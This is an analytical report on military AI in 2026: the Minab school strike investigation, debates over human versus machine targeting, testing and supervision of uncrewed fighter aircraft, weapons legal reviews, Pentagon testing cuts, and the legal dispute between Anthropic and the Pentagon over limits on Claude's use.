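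Later reports described missed chances to correct the mistake. Three sources told CNN that military officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's summary of an LA Times report. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official quoted by KEYT said the military needed to examine the failures further because they went back years and through several layers. In July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final official accounting. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November, according to O'Connor.

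The published evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike on the Minab school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to blame and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame* reports the same view from its own sources. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, concludes that Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause. O'Connor mentions press reports that list over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

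Much of this comes from anonymous officials, who may have reason to protect Maven's reputation if they bought it, or to blame the software if they approved the strike. The full findings, if released, could show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed a target that people had entered years before, and whether the pace of planning led anyone to skip a check. Until then, the best-supported explanation is that several people failed to correct old data.

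### What a longer review would have caught

More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. Rereading the same file for an hour would have been little better than reviewing it for 20 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked independent evidence.

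The reviewers needed new information, and some of it was easy to find. Public sources showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The argument is strong here because the target was a building and the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack. Commanders may have only minutes to decide whether to strike a missile launcher that is about to fire, but they can wait for a new photograph before striking a naval base.

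Software could have helped with this. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for human review. A program that rejected any target whose latest image was more than, say, 90 days old would not need AI.

A bipartisan bill reported in July would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon system. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The verification rule could catch a target that software made up, but it might not have prevented the Minab strike. An old intelligence database is a non-AI source, so a commander could comply by checking the target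 against it. Limiting the age of the evidence would address the known failure more directly.

### The hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI was taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and leaving less time to intervene. Their concern covered both autonomous weapons and software that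 leaves the final decision to a person.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, gave O'Connor two reasons for a similar view in November. The first is that operators have very little time to check that a proposed target is a legitimate military one, so they will make mistakes. The second is that a single design flaw can have outsized effects, because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A faulty rule in shared software can affect every list that depends on it, not just the few files a careless analyst might spoil. By May, Maven had more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley.

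Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Maven helped the United States hit more targets sooner, but it is hard to see what the country would have lost by taking a few more days to check fixed sites.

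Other former officials see more benefit in the software. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, accepts AI that supports an attack but not AI that controls it. By that standard, Lavender and Maven are both acceptable, whether the human reviewer rejects bad targets or approves everything.

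### People also choose the wrong targets

American forces made serious targeting errors long before the Iran war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people aboard an Iranian airliner.

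Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He is less concerned about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He added that armed forces lack features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

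Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that human analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are not a guide to current software. They also measured only object recognition, whereas the Minab strike depended on knowing what a building was being used for.

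### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known argument that machines could do better than soldiers is *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the situation is clear. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge when soldiers are killed. Arkin also expected robots to combine information from many sensors faster than people can, and to avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts existing beliefs.

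Arkin argued that robots might break the law less often than people do, though he did not claim they would be perfect. He supported this with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that would block any attack that violated rules drawn from the law of war and the force's own orders.

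Fear and anger cause war crimes, but they explain little about Gaza or Minab. The officers reviewing Lavender's names were not in a firefight, and nothing suggests that fear played a part in choosing the coordinates for the school. An ethical governor would also enforce whatever rules its owners gave it. It would not block an attack if those rules allowed 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, or if its map showed a naval base where the school stood. Arkin's argument is strongest for close combat, where soldiers under fire decide in seconds.

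### Ramos's case for the person

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own experience of close combat to argue the opposite. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for 20 hours and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

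Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that a city street is full of ambiguous behaviour. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge intent from context and social cues, whereas a computer compares its inputs with patterns it has learned.

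His own story weakens the case for this. An experienced leader with good information and strong reasons to be careful made the wrong decision in the setting where he thinks human judgment is most needed. His three sources also may not have been independent, since men who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to mistake any movement for an enemy. Arkin could cite the same action in favour of a machine that has no such expectations.

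The example of the child is more persuasive, though it shows only that the task is hard. Ramos maintains that more data and computing power will not solve it, but that is a prediction about technology, and current software might already do better than exhausted soldiers in some of these situations. What he did next supports a different argument. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A machine could not do that, even with a lower error rate, and an army might reasonably want someone who can.

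### What data would decide between them

Arkin and Ramos disagree partly about facts that armed forces could measure. A fair test would give the same scenes to soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers advised by software, then count how often each attacked the wrong people or failed to attack a real threat. Counting only wrongful attacks would give a perfect score to a machine that never fired. Arkin's case would be stronger if software alone made fewer mistakes of both kinds, including in crowded streets and against enemies trying to deceive it. Ramos's case would be stronger if soldiers advised by software caught errors that software alone missed.

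Current evaluations reveal little about how people use AI under time pressure and within a chain of command, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). Trainers could recreate those conditions in exercises and secretly add known schools and clinics to the lists of proposed targets. If reviewers rejected 30% of these sites when given 20 seconds for each and 90% when given ten minutes, the army would know how many more mistakes they made when rushed. If they rejected few in either case, it would know that they needed better information rather than more time.

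Gathering evidence from real wars requires a record of every strike, including the software's role in proposing it, the age of the intelligence, the time each reviewer spent and what the weapon hit. The Pentagon appears to lack records of the software's role in some strikes. According to Tech Policy Press, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used when it was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024.

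Researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence. The first month of the war with Iran had 13,000 strikes, which could have been enough if the military had recorded how it chose each target and investigated what each strike hit.

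## Uncrewed fighter aircraft and the problem of testing them

Armed forces can learn something about a weapon's mistakes by testing it before a war. The US Air Force is doing this with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly themselves beside piloted fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Both can carry air-to-air missiles, so a mistake by the aircraft or its supervisor could kill a friendly crew, as happened with the Patriot in 2003.

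### What the pilot orders and what the software does

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a Fury in flight for the first time. According to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026), the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the Fury's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A directive might be to patrol an area or fly ahead and inspect an approaching aircraft. The software would then work out the turns, speeds and altitudes.

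Software can also coordinate several aircraft. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew aircraft in formation and used tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

People are supposed to keep the decisions about weapons on uncrewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, writes that software may one day control them from engine start until they return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". Under that plan, they would be semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop. Military Times (2026) describes the same aim, in which pilots delegate tactical tasks but keep command authority.

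This division is a matter of policy and software settings. An aircraft that can follow another aircraft by itself and release a missile on command already has much of what an autonomous weapon needs. The software also influences the pilot's decision through which contacts it reports and where it positions the aircraft. As with loitering munitions, human control depends heavily on what the aircraft does if it loses communication after a person has approved a target.

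Both types have test-fired the AIM-120, which uses its own radar to steer in the last part of its flight. The missile can therefore hit the wrong aircraft even when a pilot has authorised an attack on the right target. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the missile's own seeker found the jet.

### From the X-62A to production

The Air Force first tried AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take back control. AI software first flew the aircraft in December 2022 and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. According to DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the trials, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during those dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights.

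In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Military Times reported that by February 2026 the Vengeance had flown its first semi-autonomous mission, carrying out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

The Air Force then bought the aircraft while it was still testing them. It awarded the first production contracts in June (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). The Fury fired its first missile in July (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Crewed fighters flew beside both types that summer but did not control them. The Vengeance fired its first missile in late November. The Air Force wants at least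 500 aircraft from this first phase by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

These tests provide limited evidence about combat. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Vengeance fired at a "digital target", so there was no real aircraft for it to find or identify. The shot could show that the missile leaves the weapons bay safely and that the aircraft obeys a command to fire, but not how well the aircraft's sensors tell an enemy from a friend.

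Larger exercises can test more of this. Emerald Flag is the first large exercise for these aircraft, according to Trevithick (2026) in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of them are taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

### A wrong turn

The first live flight with the programme's shared autonomy software included a task simple enough for an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a marked area. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a mid-air collision, he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance.

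In Search's view, operators should not override every surprise. On a conventional aircraft, unexpected behaviour usually means a fault, and a drone that loses contact follows a fixed set of approved actions. Software that has learned its behaviour may instead find a good solution that nobody anticipated. In his example, one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would fly along the new boundary, but the software might cut across the area to cover more ground. He argues that the Air Force might as well buy remotely controlled drones if operators reject everything they do not understand.

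Search wants a manual for supervising autonomy software that applies to every aircraft using it. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. For example, software trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an irregular area. The manual would also give operators measured probabilities that the software will behave in particular ways, and it would treat a task as riskier when the supervisor has little attention to spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying rules for uncrewed fighters, but Search says no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising action is clever or a malfunction.

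Search's own flight shows how hard that judgment is. He had an easy task to supervise and an expert on call, and still intervened at once, which was sensible because a collision was possible. A fighter pilot in combat will have less time and no expert. A workable rule would probably depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. An operator could let a drone take a shortcut on a patrol in empty airspace, but treat any surprise near another aircraft, or involving a weapon, as a fault.

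Measured probabilities would help with the first kind of surprise. If the software had cut corners in most simulated patrols without ever leaving the permitted area, an operator who saw it cut a corner would know that this was normal.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

People often ask Search how many drones he can fly at once. He answers that it is one if he is landing with a joystick and "potentially hundreds" if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. Robotics researchers estimate the number with a formula for "fan-out", the number of machines one person can supervise:

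fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand its situation and give the next instruction. Suppose each aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds the operator can attend to four others, so one operator can supervise five aircraft. If each aircraft needs 45 seconds of attention, the same calculation gives 2.3, so the operator can supervise only two.

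| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine instructions | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 |
| The operator also needs 5 seconds to recall what each aircraft was doing | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 |
| Each instruction needs a careful look at the sensor picture | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 2 |
| Patrol of a fixed, quiet area | 1 hour | 15 seconds | 241 |

The last row is invented, but it shows how an answer in the hundreds is possible.

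The formula assumes that all the aircraft are alike, that the two times never vary, and that the operator deals with one aircraft at a time and has no other work. It also assumes that the aircraft need attention at different times. In combat they are likely to need it at the same time, because one enemy missile can threaten the whole group.

Random variation alone causes delays. If each of five aircraft sends a request an average of 60 seconds after its last one was answered, and the operator takes an average of 15 seconds to answer, about 70% of requests will arrive while the operator is busy. The average wait will be about 19 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers almost five kilometres. These figures come from the standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times.

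Search describes a fighter pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and can give an instruction only once every five minutes. If that pilot directs four uncrewed aircraft, each gets an instruction every 20 minutes, so the plan works only if the software can operate without new instructions for that long.

Fan-out does not measure the quality of supervision, because an armed force can raise the number by shortening each interaction. Doing so would repeat the problem of Lavender's 20-second reviews. It is safer to find out in trials how long a person needs to make a sound decision about a weapon, and then calculate from that how many aircraft one person can supervise.

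### What a clean test record proves

Testers have to measure how long an aircraft can safely fly alone and how often it fails when it does. Even if it completes 300 test missions without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be well above zero. If it failed on 1% of missions, the chance of completing 300 missions without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An aircraft with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

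After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 30 clean trials give about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. This approximation does not work for very small n. For a single successful missile shot, the exact bound is 95%, so the shot proves that the aircraft can fire a missile but gives almost no information about how often it would fail to.

A 1% bound on the failure rate may not be low enough. If 500 aircraft each flew ten missions, a 1% failure rate would produce 50 failures. To rule out the one-in-4,000 error rate from the Patriot example, testers would need about 12,000 clean trials. Each failure during testing also increases the number of trials needed. With one failure, testers would need about 475 trials to get the bound down to 1%.

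The calculation requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the missions that matter. Three hundred flights over the same desert, against the same simulated enemy, largely repeat the same test. The total can also hide how little testing was done in some conditions. If 270 of the flights had a clear radio link and 30 faced jamming, the bound for jamming is about 10%, because only those 30 flights tested it.

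### After an update or a new enemy tactic

The 300 clean missions are evidence only about the version of the software that flew them. When engineers change the software, they must either show that the change cannot affect the behaviour they tested or start counting again. Showing this is difficult with machine learning. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that even small changes to the data or the training process can alter a model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are hard to interpret.

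Frequent updates can leave every version poorly tested. If the Air Force flew ten test missions a week and retrained the software every two weeks, each version would get 20 missions. Even if all 20 succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%. Yet there are good reasons to update. Wood and Hamilton note that models benefit from retraining on current war-zone data, and that testing one version can take longer than producing the next.

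A new enemy tactic undermines the test result even if the software stays the same. Suppose an enemy starts using a new decoy that the aircraft will meet on one mission in five. The 300 trials did not include that decoy. If the software failed every time it met one, the overall failure rate would be about 20%, and the Air Force could not rule this out from the old trials. The true rate might be much lower, but the Air Force would need new trials to know.

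Simulators can help because they can run thousands of missions overnight and repeat every old scenario after an update. *Search* recommends using them to map how reliable the software is at different tasks. But any reliability bound calculated this way applies to the simulator, where the sensor data may be cleaner than in a real fight. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, and real flights can then check whether it predicts them correctly.

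Engineers can also place a simple conventional program between the learned software and the flight controls. This program could block any turn that would take the aircraft outside its area or too close to another aircraft. Engineers can test it separately and leave it unchanged when they retrain the learned software. It might have prevented the kind of turn that Search had to correct, but it could not help the pilot determine whether a distant aircraft was hostile.

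### Do explanations help the operator?

If nobody can test the software under all conditions, the operator has to catch some of its mistakes. The operator's display can help by showing the reasons for the software's actions, for example that the aircraft is turning left because a right turn would cross a boundary.

Experiments on whether software's explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results. Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked 30 people to manage a group of uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended plans. When the software also displayed its reasoning, the participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, with no measurable increase in workload. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people tasks such as judging product reviews and answering law school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the software's answer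 whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than the answer alone did. The encouraging result in *Black Box Warfare* does not show that explanations led the Israeli personnel to choose correctly more often.

A likely reason for the difference is that some explanations can be checked. An operator can compare "a right turn would cross the boundary" with the map. A label such as "hostile fighter, 93%" makes the identification seem more certain without giving any evidence for it. The software also generates the explanation, which may not describe the calculation that produced the turn.

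Explanations also take time to read. If reading one adds ten seconds to a 15-second interaction, an operator who could supervise five aircraft can supervise only three. The Air Force could test whether explanations are worth the extra time by giving crews the same decisions with and without them, including many in which the software is wrong.

### The lawyers' review

Lawyers depend on the same test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, reviewers can watch a demonstration of the weapon, or read the plan for its use and reports by its maker or by scientists. The rule is based on the assumption that development takes long enough for a state to complete this review.

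The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton say it has reviewed the legality of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. One Pentagon directive requires a legal review of "all new or modified weapons" and another requires an authorised attorney to carry it out, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The attorney assesses whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. This legal review is separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons.

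Retraining makes it hard to decide when a weapon has been "modified". A lawyer can read the specifications of a new rifle barrel, but a drone with a retrained model may have the same code and hardware as before, and only tests can reveal whether it still distinguishes a tank from an ambulance. If every retraining counts as a modification, lawyers could face a new review every two weeks, but if none does, a weapon could gradually become very different from the one they approved. A sensible threshold would be a measured change in behaviour on a fixed set of legally important cases, such as ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

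Pressure to review weapons faster is growing. The Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* argues for rethinking weapons reviews after the Pentagon decided in July 2025 to buy drones much more quickly. Wood and Hamilton think removing bureaucracy will not solve the problem, because machine learning is hard to test quickly under any procedure. They also warn that many seemingly unnecessary rules exist because of earlier accidents, some deadly.

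They propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. Companies could decide when to ask for advice, and review would run alongside development instead of starting when the weapon is ready to deploy. They argue that a late review leaves buyers lagging behind the technology, and that any defect it finds may force the company to redo every version built on it. For example, an adviser might tell a company in the second month of development that its description of an armoured vehicle also fits an armoured ambulance. Discovering this two years later could mean retraining and retesting the whole system.

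This idea is modest and practical, and the paper calls it "no silver bullet". Since companies would ask for advice only when they wanted it, a careless company could avoid the advisers. An adviser who has helped to design a weapon may also find it hard to criticise, so somebody else should make the final decision. Early advice reduces rework but not the number of trials. A company that wants to show a failure rate below 1% still needs about 300 trials without a failure on the finished version.

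### The Pentagon's testing office

The armed services run most tests of their own weapons, which they are often eager to acquire. Congress therefore created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office oversees realistic testing and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

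The Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two thirds, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's budget table, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion over the same period, though Congress sets the final amounts.

The office had already lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation, saying the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior officials told the magazine the cuts might speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

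According to Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). But the remaining staff said they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

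New kinds of weapon may be the most likely to escape oversight. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and purchases, called the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some testing requirements.

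Independent testing matters more than usual for software that changes every few weeks, although Hegseth is right that two layers of testers can duplicate work. The results depend heavily on how the testers count. A service in a hurry could combine flights from before and after an update, or treat a failure as an exception and leave it out of the total. Someone outside the programme needs the time and the data to notice. As Liang points out, the Senate's draft defence bill would have made this same office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies.

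By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed from its website all of the office's unclassified annual reports, the public's main source of information about the results. In the August letter, the members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain what analysis lay behind the decision.

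## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that built a piece of software, like the Pentagon's own testers, may judge it unready for war, and may refuse to sell it for certain uses. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

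Two federal courts have since ruled, one for each side. The most detailed account of the events is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Until shortly before the dispute became public, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's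 *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. His AI strategy memorandum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) interprets this to mean that military AI must meet only the general legal standard for force, not a special, higher one.

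Under such a contract, a supplier could not object if the Pentagon used its model in a system that finds and attacks tanks without anyone's approval, provided the attacks were lawful. The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 would still apply, but the Pentagon wrote those rules and can change or waive them without asking a supplier.

### The deadline

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

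Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Both sides publicly disclaimed similar uses but disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should forbid them.

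At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The next day the United States attacked Iran, with Claude still in use alongside the Maven targeting system.

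Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page justification, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had demanded "an approval role" in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael nevertheless sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the label was in effect. O'Brien and Toropin called this step unprecedented in *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*.

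### What other companies accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, began its own talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a risk. He announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's deadline passed.

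In a post quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026), Altman said OpenAI's principles ruled out mass surveillance inside the United States and required "human responsibility for the use of force", even with autonomous weapons. He added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy and that the agreement included them. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, according to The Washington Times (2026).

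A requirement of "human responsibility" is less strict than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. A commander who marks a search area and launches drones that choose their own targets can accept responsibility for the result, though nobody approves the individual attacks. If the agreement only repeats existing policy, it may also offer little protection when that policy changes. Its strength depends on the contract's wording, particularly whether it fixes the rules as they stood in February 2026.

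Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. Anthropic published an apology for the memo, which he had written within hours of the government's announcements.

In May the Pentagon announced classified AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the start-up Reflection, according to TechYes. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to "lawful" use of their systems, and Google had reportedly accepted similar terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

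### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and Lin's court in California heard the challenge under that law. The other, a 2018 law on government purchasing, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

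Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS News. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label under the 2018 law. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the law on sabotage. She thought a genuine fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or with Michael's email of 4 March. In April, government agencies had also begun working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

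The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

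The different laws explain much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, and Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press among its reasons. The majority concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. The sequence of events partly supports that view, because Anthropic had long campaigned for AI safety without losing its access.

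On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force.

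### Why the Pentagon rejects a supplier's limits

Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, and Congress can forbid a use it considers dangerous, but neither can easily hold a software company's executives to account for a military decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit's majority similarly held that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

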